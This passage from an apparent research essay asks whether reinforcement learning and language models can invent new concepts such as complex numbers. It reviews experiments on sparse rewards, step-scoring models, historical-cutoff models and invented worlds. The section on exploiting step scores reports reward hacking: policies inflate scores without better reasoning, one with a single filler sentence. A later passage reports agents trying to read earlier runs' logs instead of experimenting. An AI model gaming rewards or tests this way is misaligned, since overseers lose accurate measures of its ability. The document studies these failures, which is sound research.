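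The team also traced every mutation in one successful lineage, where EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 helped the program, 48 made no difference and 18 harmed it. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful, because it destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND and more than halved its fitness. When the team reversed that mutation, the program could no longer compute EQU. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. Cardano's substitution is a similar setback, because it raises the degree of the equation from three to six.

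Avida simulates evolution, not reinforcement learning. It has no policy that training adjusts towards higher reward, and mutations occur whether or not they help. But both processes can make a variant more common only after it has appeared and earned something. A population without any EQU programs is much like a policy that has not yet reached a reward. Selection continues, but it acts only on how fast the programs copy themselves. That pressure may even have worked against EQU, since programs in successful lineages tended to grow longer before EQU appeared.

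Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built on simpler rewarded ones. They reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The objection matters more for a learning agent, because someone has to supply the simpler tasks. But the team didn't have to know a route to EQU. They rewarded every function of one or two inputs except a trivial one, and set the rewards by counting *nand* operations. This worked because the tasks share parts. In the traced lineage, the first program to compute EQU needed 35 of its instructions for that function, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

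Some blind search remained even with all the rewards, because no single mutation of the ancestor produces even the easiest function. Rewarding simpler functions reduced how much had to be found by chance. Reaching EQU also never required defining anything new, because EQU combines instructions that were available from the start.

### The star-graph experiment

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, put a language model behind a zero-reward barrier on purpose. Their task uses a star graph, which is a central point with several branches that never meet. The model sees a shuffled list of links, the number of the central point and the number at the end of one branch, and must write out the path between them. With the links

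81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81, 124–199,

the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. The hard version has ten branches of length ten.

The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version. A model that could follow a branch to its end without mistakes would be right one time in ten by picking branches at random. So the model seems to have lacked a more basic skill than choosing the right branch.

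Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that uses only the outcome reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO estimates how much each reasoning step raises the chance of success.
- Rewarding Progress makes the same kind of estimate with a separate helper model and adds it to the outcome reward.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

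All four stayed at zero on the hard version but learned the task on graphs with three branches of length three, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

VinePPO's failure follows from how it scores steps. It pauses a solution after each step, lets the policy finish from there three times, and takes the average reward as the value V of that point. The advantage of step i is then

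Aᵢ = V(after step i) − V(before step i).

The method scores each step separately, but all the scores come from the same outcome reward. If none of the continuations succeeds, every V is zero and so is every difference. A step that raised the chance of success from one in a billion to one in a million would be a great advance, but three continuations would almost certainly not detect it.

The learner still failed when Prakash and Buvanesh used helpers that could finish the task, which should avoid this problem. One helper, trained on graphs with five branches of length five, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Another, trained on a mixture of these smaller graphs and the hard ones, solved about 85%. About 50% of the step scores were no longer zero with the first helper and about 60% with the second, but the learner's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

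Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers were too unlike the learner. A strong helper may finish from a position where the learner can't, so its scores don't show which steps the learner can build on. Some of the scores may also have been noise, because each value came from only three continuations. If the chance of success is one half both before and after a step, the two estimates still differ about 69% of the time.

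Ordinary outcome reward did work when the training set mixed easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportion, though the result depended on which easier graphs were added.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Hard graphs learned? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes | Learned a search that carried over |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No | Often tried only two branches, then answered |
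| 5 branches of length 2 | No | Looked up the answer in the list of links and never backtracked |
| All three kinds | Yes | Learned every kind of graph in the mixture |

In the two failures, training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. The method in the last row is the most useful in practice because it doesn't require knowing in advance which easier examples will help. The helper trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the hard graphs without having practised on any. This may explain why the method works, since a model that masters the smaller graphs probably already earns some reward on the larger ones.

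The experiment covers one puzzle and one small model. Best-of-N training failed, and it also became unstable on smaller graphs that plain Dr. GRPO could learn. This may be due to the implementation rather than the method, because Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of some methods that had no official code. The easier graphs also have to be solvable from the start. In a blog post about the study, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions also helped, but they excluded it because they wanted to know what could be done without such solutions.

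### One competition problem and one film quotation

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report the most striking gain from partial credit. Working mainly at the University of Washington, they took one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

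The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). If the first factor is zero, then x = 2k and y = −3k for some integer k, and the limits allow 67 values of k. If the second is zero, then x = 3k and y = 4k, which allows 51 values. Both lists include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The team started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the unmodified model, one given extra training on the correct answer, and one trained away from it. They then applied reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward for the correct number or a dense reward for partial progress, and measured success over 128 samples.

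| Training | Trained towards the answer | Unmodified | Trained away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

For the dense reward, another language model with 32 billion parameters checked each attempt for five milestones: setting up a correct algebraic approach (0.05 points), finding the relations between x and y (0.05), applying the limits (0.10), counting one case correctly (0.15), and subtracting the pair counted twice (0.25). The correct answer earned 1 point, and the answer 118, which results from forgetting to subtract the repeated pair, earned 0.6. Attempts lost points for repeating themselves or leaving out a properly marked final answer.

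Only someone who had already solved the problem could have written this reward, because it contains the answer, the most likely wrong answer and the main steps in between. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is idealised. They wanted to know whether an accurate dense reward can teach a model to do something it rarely does, and for this problem it could.

Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that such a reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, contrary to the coverage view. But 3.92% is about five correct answers in 128, which is rare but well above zero. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 27% of the time, so a zero-reward barrier can't explain why sparse reward did so badly. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it could have improved partly by learning to write the answer, 117. However,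 they found that some of its solutions took different routes from the one they had taught the other version.

The model trained away from the answer started with no successes. Its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer. An attempt earns 0.6 for reaching all five milestones and then answering wrongly, or for just answering 118. Partial credit may only have moved the barrier to the last step, because if every attempt in a group earns the same 0.6, a method such as GRPO has no differences to learn from, just as when they all earn zero.

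The same team ran a simpler test in which the model had to produce a line adapted from the film *Forrest Gump*: "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". The sparse reward required the exact words. The dense reward was

1 − D/n,

where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation and n is the length of the longer of the two. The quotation has 68 characters, so a version that ends in "gonna be" instead of "gonna get" needs two changes and scores about 0.97.

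| Unmodified model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dense reward helped when the model already produced the quotation occasionally. Qwen3-8B hadn't produced it once in 10,000 samples and didn't learn it under either reward, even though the dense reward is computed from the quotation itself and scores close attempts higher than distant ones. Giving near misses a near-perfect score also has a drawback. One model that had already practised the quotation ended up producing exact copies less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

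Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of 3.52%, close to the 3.92% on the competition problem. After about 40 updates without visible progress, training with sparse reward raised its success rate to almost 100%. The starting success rate therefore doesn't by itself determine whether outcome reward works.

### Smaller tasks and scored steps

The cases that began with no successes give a fairly consistent picture.

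| Task | Added reward or practice | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQU in Avida | Rewards for eight simpler functions | 0 of 50 populations | 23 of 50 populations |
| Hard star graphs | Practice on 5 branches of length 5 | 0% | about 85% |
| Hard star graphs | Step scores from a stronger helper | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, model trained away from the answer | Credit for five milestones | 0% | 0% |
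| Film quotation, Qwen3-8B | Credit for similar text | 0% | 0% |

In both successes, the learner earned full reward for finishing a smaller task, and an automatic check could confirm that it had finished. In the failures, it earned partial credit for an unfinished or incorrect attempt at the hard task. Finishing a smaller task leaves the learner with something that works and can be reused, while a higher score on a failed attempt may only mean that the attempt looks more like a success.

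Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Manufactoria experiment is a clear exception, because credit for passing some of the test cases got learning started. That partial credit also came from automatic checks. Passing 12 of 20 tapes means a program works on those 12, but a text that shares 12 characters with a quotation may be no closer to it in any useful sense.

The size of the rewards matters too. In 20 of Avida's 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU broke at least one simpler function. The programs could withstand the loss because EQU earned a larger reward than any other function. Clay and colleagues similarly gave later milestones larger rewards so that the model wouldn't stop at the first few.

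### Models that score reasoning steps

Most mathematics problems don't come with a list of milestones, so researchers often use a process reward model, a language model trained or prompted to score individual reasoning steps. It learns from earlier solutions to other problems, and in principle it can score steps in a failed attempt.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found plenty for such a model to reward. In 3,000 incorrect attempts at mathematics problems, 88% contained at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of an attempt was correct. They also tested 30 AIME problems. On eight of them, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. (It had 32 continuations for each opening, so it also had many more tries.)

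Liu and colleagues use the process reward model only to find the first wrong step. A correct solution earns 1 as usual, and a failed one earns 0.5 for the part before the mistake, so the learner gets a signal even when the whole group fails. They prove that on a simple tree of H steps with few correct paths, learning takes at least about 2^H/H attempts with outcome reward and at most about H with their method, leaving out logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 attempts against 20. The theorem assumes the learner gets feedback on each correct step, which the process reward model has to provide.

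On real problems the gain is much smaller. The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with step scores averaged in | Reward up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Averaging the step scores into the reward left all three models worse than outcome reward alone did. The first-error method gained less than two points on each, but it raised pass@128 on AIME problems by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so training did more than make the models repeat solutions they already found easily.

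Two other papers from 2026 address groups in which every attempt fails. *VeriGate* (2026) uses step scores only when the verifier gives every attempt the same score, and only to compare steps with one another. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trains a model to estimate whether each step in a simulated household task made progress. In one group of eight failures, the model gave high scores to opening the fridge and the microwave and to picking up a potato, and scores near zero to actions that did nothing. The trained agent solved two example tasks in nine steps each, while agents from two other methods reached the 50-step limit.

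Partial progress is easier to score in household tasks than in algebra. Going somewhere new or handling an object is often progress whatever the household task, while algebra has no such general sign of progress.

Training the scorer can run into the same barrier as training the agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistakes in agents' attempts. The model scores zero on a failed attempt unless it catches at least one real mistake, so if no analysis in a group catches one, the model learns nothing from that score. The researchers therefore added a reward for correctly judging whether the whole attempt succeeded, which they could do because they had correct labels for every step.

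### How learners exploit step scores

A process reward model only estimates whether a step is good, so a learner trained on its scores can find ways to raise them without reasoning better. In Liu and colleagues' first version, the learner split its work into many tiny steps because more of the text then came before the first error. They fixed this by not rewarding the last stretch before the error. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned reward for matching human criticisms learned to repeat the same criticism. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

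In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy's reward can rise without its answers improving. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With a Skywork model as the scorer, reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reward reached the maximum of 1 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. That scorer checks for wrong steps, and the policy had learned to write a single sentence that contains none: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

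To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but this doesn't show that the mathematics was good, since almost none of the training answers were correct.

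The experiment is a harsh test because the policy was small, the problems were very hard for it, and no outcome reward offset errors in the step scores. But an agent behind a zero-reward barrier also has only step scores to learn from, since its outcome reward is always zero. Liu and colleagues got modest gains from the same Qwen scorer, but they also rewarded correct answers and used problems that their models could often solve. Process reward models therefore seem most reliable on problems that the learner already solves often enough to learn from outcome reward alone.

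### What a score for Cardano's steps would require

Suppose an agent working on x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 has written x = u + v and then introduced a symbol s with s² = −3/4. A step scorer has to rate that symbol before any attempt has succeeded.

VinePPO would score the step that introduces s by how often the agent's continuations from that step reach the solution. The step gets a high score only if the agent can already calculate with s, so that some continuations succeed. If the agent always stops at the square root of a negative number, every continuation fails and the score is zero.

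Milestones like those of Clay and colleagues could give immediate credit for the symbol, but they would be a summary of Cardano's method with points for each step.

A scorer that looks for the first error needs rules for what counts as an error. Under sixteenth-century rules, the first error is the square root of a negative number, so the scorer would reward everything before it and penalise the one step the agent has to take. A scorer trained on modern mathematics would accept the root, but only because its training data included complex numbers. If the test is whether an agent can invent complex numbers, that scorer's reward would reveal the idea. Checking correctness also isn't enough to identify useful steps, because x = u + 7 is as valid a substitution as x = u + v but doesn't help solve the equation.

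Rewarding smaller finished tasks, as Lenski and colleagues did, takes less knowledge of the route. The ordinary practice problems for the cubic don't include the missing step, but a change in what the verifier accepts would create some that do. Cardano's problem of dividing 10 into two parts with product 40 leads to x² − 10x + 40 = 0. If the verifier accepts a new symbol with a stated square, then x = 5 + s with s² = −15 is a complete solution, since

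(5 + s)² − 10(5 + s) + 40 = 15 + s² = 0.

An agent could find this by a short search, earn full reward, and learn to keep calculating after the square root of a negative number appears, a habit it could then apply to the cubic. Whoever wrote the verifier wouldn't need to know how to solve a cubic, but they would have to decide in advance that 5 + s counts as an answer. Cardano wrote down the equivalent of that answer himself and thought it useless.

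## Whether systems kept from a concept have rediscovered it

AlphaProof and today's large language models already had access to complex numbers, so they can't show whether a machine could invent them. A more revealing experiment is to withhold a concept from a system and check whether the system finds it.

### Chess and Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. Starting from random moves, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During training it found several of the standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries, and later it preferred previously unknown variants. It mastered ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners encounter them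 in their first lessons.

AlphaZero repeated this in chess. The 12 openings most common in a large database of human games all turned up regularly in its self-play games. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts inside its network. They took quantities that chess players care about, such as material balance or king safety, and tried to predict each one from the network's internal activity with a weighted sum. Many of these predictions became accurate as AlphaZero trained. The method can find only concepts that researchers already know how to measure.

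Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players lack. They searched the network's activity for patterns that separate the program's chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it taught an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to find good moves in new positions, and if it was hard to reconstruct from the activity that human games produce. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again on new positions. All four did better the second time. The sample is tiny, and practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that self-play had produced ideas unfamiliar even to experts.

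Games are an easier case than the cubic because every game ends in a result. Between equally strong players, each result carries close to one bit of information, so 4.9 million games of Go supply nearly 4.9 million bits. A solver that succeeds once in a million attempts gets about 105 bits from 4.9 million attempts.

The set of moves AlphaZero can choose from in chess is also fixed. Its network has 4,672 outputs, one for each kind of move from each square, and training can improve how the network ranks them but can't add another. In Asvin G.'s terms, everything it learned was an implicit concept. Inventing √−1 is more like adding a new piece to chess and working out how it should move.

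### An agent that learned to solve equations

*Symbolic Equation Solving via Reinforcement Learning* (Dabelow and Ueda, 2024) came closer to the cubic by training an agent on linear equations such as 3x + 4 = x − 2. The agent uses a calculator that stores expressions in a stack. It can copy part of the equation onto the stack, put a constant there, or combine the top two entries by addition, multiplication or exponentiation. It can then add the top entry to both sides of the equation or multiply both sides by it. It earns a reward only for solving the equation, minus small penalties for leaving unused terms on the stack or making assumptions such as x ≠ 0.

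The calculator has no subtraction or division, so the agent has to build them. To solve 2x = 6, it can copy the 2, put −1 on the stack, raise 2 to the power −1, and multiply both sides by the result. The smallest version of the system offers 18 actions, so random choices produce exactly these four in a row about once in 105,000 tries. But an attempt can last 100 steps, and some training equations start out easy. The coefficients are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and about one equation in 220 already has the form ax = b. Cases like this probably supplied the first rewards.

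The agent succeeded only sporadically for about five million updates. Its success rate then rose quickly to almost 100% on equations with whole-number coefficients, but it solved only about half of those with fractions. Further training on fractions raised its success rate to at least 99.8% on both.

Dabelow and Ueda also had a second agent write the practice problems. This agent starts from a solved equation, scrambles it, and earns a reward if the solver fails. The solver did worse when trained only on these problems than when trained on randomly generated equations. But the problems helped as a warm-up for harder equations containing a second symbol. With the warm-up, the solver eventually reached at least 94.2% on every test set, compared with at least 86.5% for the best agent without it.

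The agent also solved at least 98.9% of equations with complex coefficients, but it didn't need to discover anything about complex numbers. The designers gave it i as a constant, alongside 0, 1 and −1, and SymPy did all the simplification. To solve (2 + i)x = 5, the agent can use the same four actions as before: copy the coefficient, put −1 on the stack, take the power and multiply. The agent needs no rule for i, because SymPy already contains the rule i² = −1 and returns x = 2 − i, and linear equations with real coefficients can be solved without i at all.

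SymPy may have helped a great deal with ordinary numbers too. Dabelow and Ueda note that Poesia and colleagues (2021) tried the same learning method, deep Q-learning, in a system that worked from basic algebraic axioms, and found no reliable strategy. Dabelow and Ueda's agent did discover how to combine given operations into inverse ones, with a reward only for the finished answer.

### Rediscovering homology from polyhedra

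In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F, the number of corners minus edges plus faces, equals 2 for every polyhedron. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The conjecture fails for a solid picture frame, which has a hole through it and gives 0 for this number, now called the Euler characteristic. Explaining the exception eventually led mathematicians to homology, a way of describing holes with algebra, and Henri Poincaré proved the corrected formula in 1895.

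Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, set out to see whether a program could repeat this step. Divide a surface into triangles and make two tables, one showing which edges meet which corners and the other showing which triangles meet which edges. Each table is a matrix. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is easy to compute. If the two ranks are r₁ and r₂, homology defines three numbers:

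b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂.

The first counts the separate pieces of the surface. For an ordinary closed surface in one piece, the second is twice the number of holes, and the third is 1. A tetrahedron has V = 4, E = 6, F = 4 and both ranks equal to 3, which gives 1, 0 and 1. A ring-shaped surface made of 14 triangles has V = 7, E = 21 and ranks 6 and 13, which gives 1, 2 and 1. In general the ranks cancel, so

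b₀ − b₁ + b₂ = V − E + F.

The program had to find both sides of this equation and state a relation between them.

One agent proposes conjectures by steering a program that searches for formulas that fit the data. A second agent chooses which surfaces the first one sees and earns a reward for preventing it from reaching a provable statement. The first agent gets its largest reward when an automated prover proves a conjecture that passes some basic checks, and a small reward for longer statements. Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested the resulting versions on spheres and ring-shaped surfaces.

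| Version | Statements produced | Using V − E + F | Using b₁ | Proven statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 410 | 2.47% | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| No reward for proof | 750 | 2.44% | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No second agent | 389 | 2.39% | 4.63% | 5.90% |

Only the full system produced a statement relating the two definitions. This is evidence that a reward for proof can favour a useful concept even when the reward is not defined in terms of that concept. But the version without that reward, which aimed only for longer statements, used V − E + F as often as the full system did, and b₁ more than half as often. Learning to guide the search seems to have mattered more than the reward for proof.

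The conjecturing program hasn't read any mathematics, so the experiment avoids one of the main problems with language models. Some runs used a language model as the prover, but runs with prewritten proofs gave similar results.

The system received a good deal in advance. Its variables were the ranks, the dimensions and the nullities (the number of columns minus the rank), and its premises included the theorem that connects them. In the first experiment it was also told that b₀ and b₂ equal 1. With these variables, b₁ is one nullity minus one rank. The two ranks, two nullities and three dimensions allow only 42 expressions that subtract one quantity from another. Choosing to describe a polyhedron by matrices and their ranks was much of the historical breakthrough, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to control for.

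The researchers think a second experiment, which left out the premises about b₀ and b₂, essentially meets a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris. Harris had asked whether a program given Euclid's axioms and left to make its own constructions would rediscover the Euler characteristic. Starting from those axioms is much harder than starting from a table of ranks.

The system also had no way to identify b₁ as important. The full version produced 522 different formulas as building blocks, and the team picked out those it recognised. A reward for provable statements can't make this selection, because empty statements are often the easiest to prove. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. One common test of a simplified model checks whether its variables predict their own future. A model that replaces every state with zero passes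 perfectly, because it predicts zero and always gets zero. In practice, it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, though it contained no information about any of them. Aggarwal and colleagues needed their basic checks for the same reason.

### Language models trained on old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, which is to train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zahavy used the example of general relativity to argue that current language models can't make such a leap.

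How much a model would have to discover depends on the cutoff date of its training text. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need. A model trained on everything written up to the end of 1911 would start with his main physical insight but would still have to find the equations. A test of whether a model could reach that insight would need training text that stops before 1907.

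In more detailed plans for such an Einstein test, a committee would pick a breakthrough that the system's builders don't know in advance and remove all later knowledge from the training data. Experts would then act as research assistants, giving the system the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. They would have to explain the open problem without drawing attention to clues whose importance is clear only in hindsight.

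Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is a small version of this test. His model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla trained it further on physics texts, taught it to follow instructions, and then used reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model is given experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It must explain why the old theory fails, and its reward depends on how well it reasons about physics.

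Hla reported that the model, when shown such results, sometimes wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal. He judged the model too small for real reasoning and saw only glimpses of intuition in its answers. This version scored 0.58 on his own physics evaluation, and he names a later version as the best. The card doesn't give a scale, so the score is mainly useful for comparing his versions.

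Even a perfect answer would leave two doubts. The training questions cover exactly the experiments that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had many puzzling results to choose from and no way to know which would overturn the theory. The reward also has to come from a grader who can tell a promising explanation from a poor one. If the grader compares explanations with modern physics, the reward contains part of the answer, as it did when Clay and colleagues gave credit for milestones they already knew. A model trained for hundreds of updates on such scores could learn to talk about "definite quantities" because those words earn reward.

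A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). When its builders, Levine and colleagues, showed it short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, it wrote some simple ones of its own. This shows that a model can pick up a later idea from examples, but because the examples supply the idea, it is closer to learning from a textbook than to inventing something.

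### Leaked text and weak models

Text from after the cutoff is hard to keep out of the training data. When Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913, they found modern material throughout scanned old books. Libraries had added ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, and scanning had left web addresses and code. They also report that an earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London text produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", and that Talkie-1930 can name the US president of 1936.

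Later training can reintroduce modern ideas. To make a historical model answer questions, developers usually train it on examples written by people or by a modern language model. Luo and colleagues instead required every example answer to come from an old document and to use only words found in it, apart from a short list of common function words. But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people checked for later knowledge.

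A further test measured the probability that TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models gave lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from a modern Llama model changed comparatively little over time. These results confirm that most later text is gone, but they can't rule out a leak about one particular discovery, and a single page on relativity would be enough to invalidate Hassabis's test. If later text made up just one millionth of the 54 billion tokens in TypewriterLM's corpus, that would be 54,000 tokens, the length of a short book.

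Filtering also leaves little text to learn from, and the resulting models are weak. Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing among four answers would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's base model) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
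| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions assume modern knowledge or wording, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, Hla's base model does no better than guessing on the harder ones. If such a model fails to find relativity, that is very weak evidence that a stronger model with the same cutoff would also fail. A success would be much more informative, if nothing from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data.

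Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests removing one result from a strong modern model, along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts from which the model could piece it together. The model would then try to derive the result again, and a proof assistant such as Lean would check the proof. Yang proposes pilot studies on a moderately difficult theorem and on a standard method for finding a word in a text, but reports no experiment.

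Unlearning preserves the model's general ability, which training only on historical text does not, but it often hides knowledge without erasing it. Yang cites work in which a little extra training or a well-chosen prompt brought forgotten material back. Complex numbers would be especially hard to remove because they are used in electrical engineering, quantum mechanics and the study of waves. Removing only the algebra would leave hundreds of hints in these subjects, but removing the subjects as well would make the model much less useful.

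### Recognising a new idea when the names are hidden

Historical cutoffs and unlearning are both meant to remove an idea from a model. An easier method is to leave the model unchanged and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes such a test on a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. In each trial, the model is given two candidate explanations and has to pick the one that reinterprets the existing theory.

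Three of the five cases come from the history of science. One compares Einstein's relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which retained an undetectable medium for light called the aether. Another concerns distant exploding stars that looked too faint, either because the universe's expansion is speeding up or because dust dims them. The third compares quasicrystals, whose atoms follow a pattern that never quite repeats, with ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers invented the other two cases as controls.

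The model received every case in three forms. The first used the familiar names, the second replaced them with neutral labels but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fits, and the third removed the statistics too.

| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating universe or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
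| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from picking at random. It still scored 100% on relativity, probably because that formula contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which anyone who has studied the theory would recognise whatever the letters stand for. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials with hidden names.

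The researchers conclude that in these cases the model seemed to recall the right answer instead of judging the explanations. But showing the names also raised its score from 25% to 83% on cases the researchers had invented, which it can't have read about. Ordinary words may make a problem easier to understand, or hint at which explanation is the new one. The researchers note that changing names lowers accuracy even on primary-school arithmetic. So the test shows that names help a great deal, but memory may be only part of the reason. The test also covers only one fairly small model and five cases, and choosing between two finished explanations is much easier than thinking of one.

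Disguising the cubic would have the same problem as disguising relativity. A modern model would recognise x³ = 15x + 4 whatever letters were used, and would recognise the square root of a negative number just as easily.

### Invented worlds

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, built five invented worlds and let language models investigate them. Because the worlds don't exist, the models can't have read the answers. According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and each has about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. The AI system, called Albert, has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. One copy of the model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats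 until the system submits a theory.

Results varied by world. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds contained rules that no model found. Models released in the preceding six months scored considerably higher than earlier ones.

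These results contradict the claim that language models can only repeat rules from their training data. But the scoring was generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. A system could therefore do well by submitting many guesses. ARIA also used language models to grade which rules a theory got right, although people checked many of the grades.

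Contamination was a problem in ARIA's early runs, where agents could reach the logs of previous attempts and some tried to read them instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another. It also raises the possibility that the worlds might favour the models if models helped to create them.

An unfamiliar rule may use only familiar concepts. For example, anyone who knows about weight and speed can state a law that heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones, even though it would be false on Earth. ARIA keeps its rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check whether any of them requires a concept the models lack. ARIA leaves open whether models can invent new categories and invites suggestions for an experiment that would settle the question.

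The invented worlds also provide much more feedback than the cubic, because each experiment returns a measurement and a wrong hypothesis usually leads to a wrong prediction that the system can detect. Many important concepts didn't arise this way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight from particle physics and finds that its own measurement-based methods account for only two. For four of the others, the argument came before any experiment. For example, physicists introduced the charm quark because it cancelled out certain processes in the theory that had not been observed, and they found the quark only later. Bombelli likewise accepted the new numbers because they made the formula agree with solutions he already had.

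### The missing test for complex numbers

Nobody appears to have trained a system on the mathematics of the 1530s and tested whether it invents complex numbers. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI's contributions to physics and sorted discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two kinds and put a question mark under the third.

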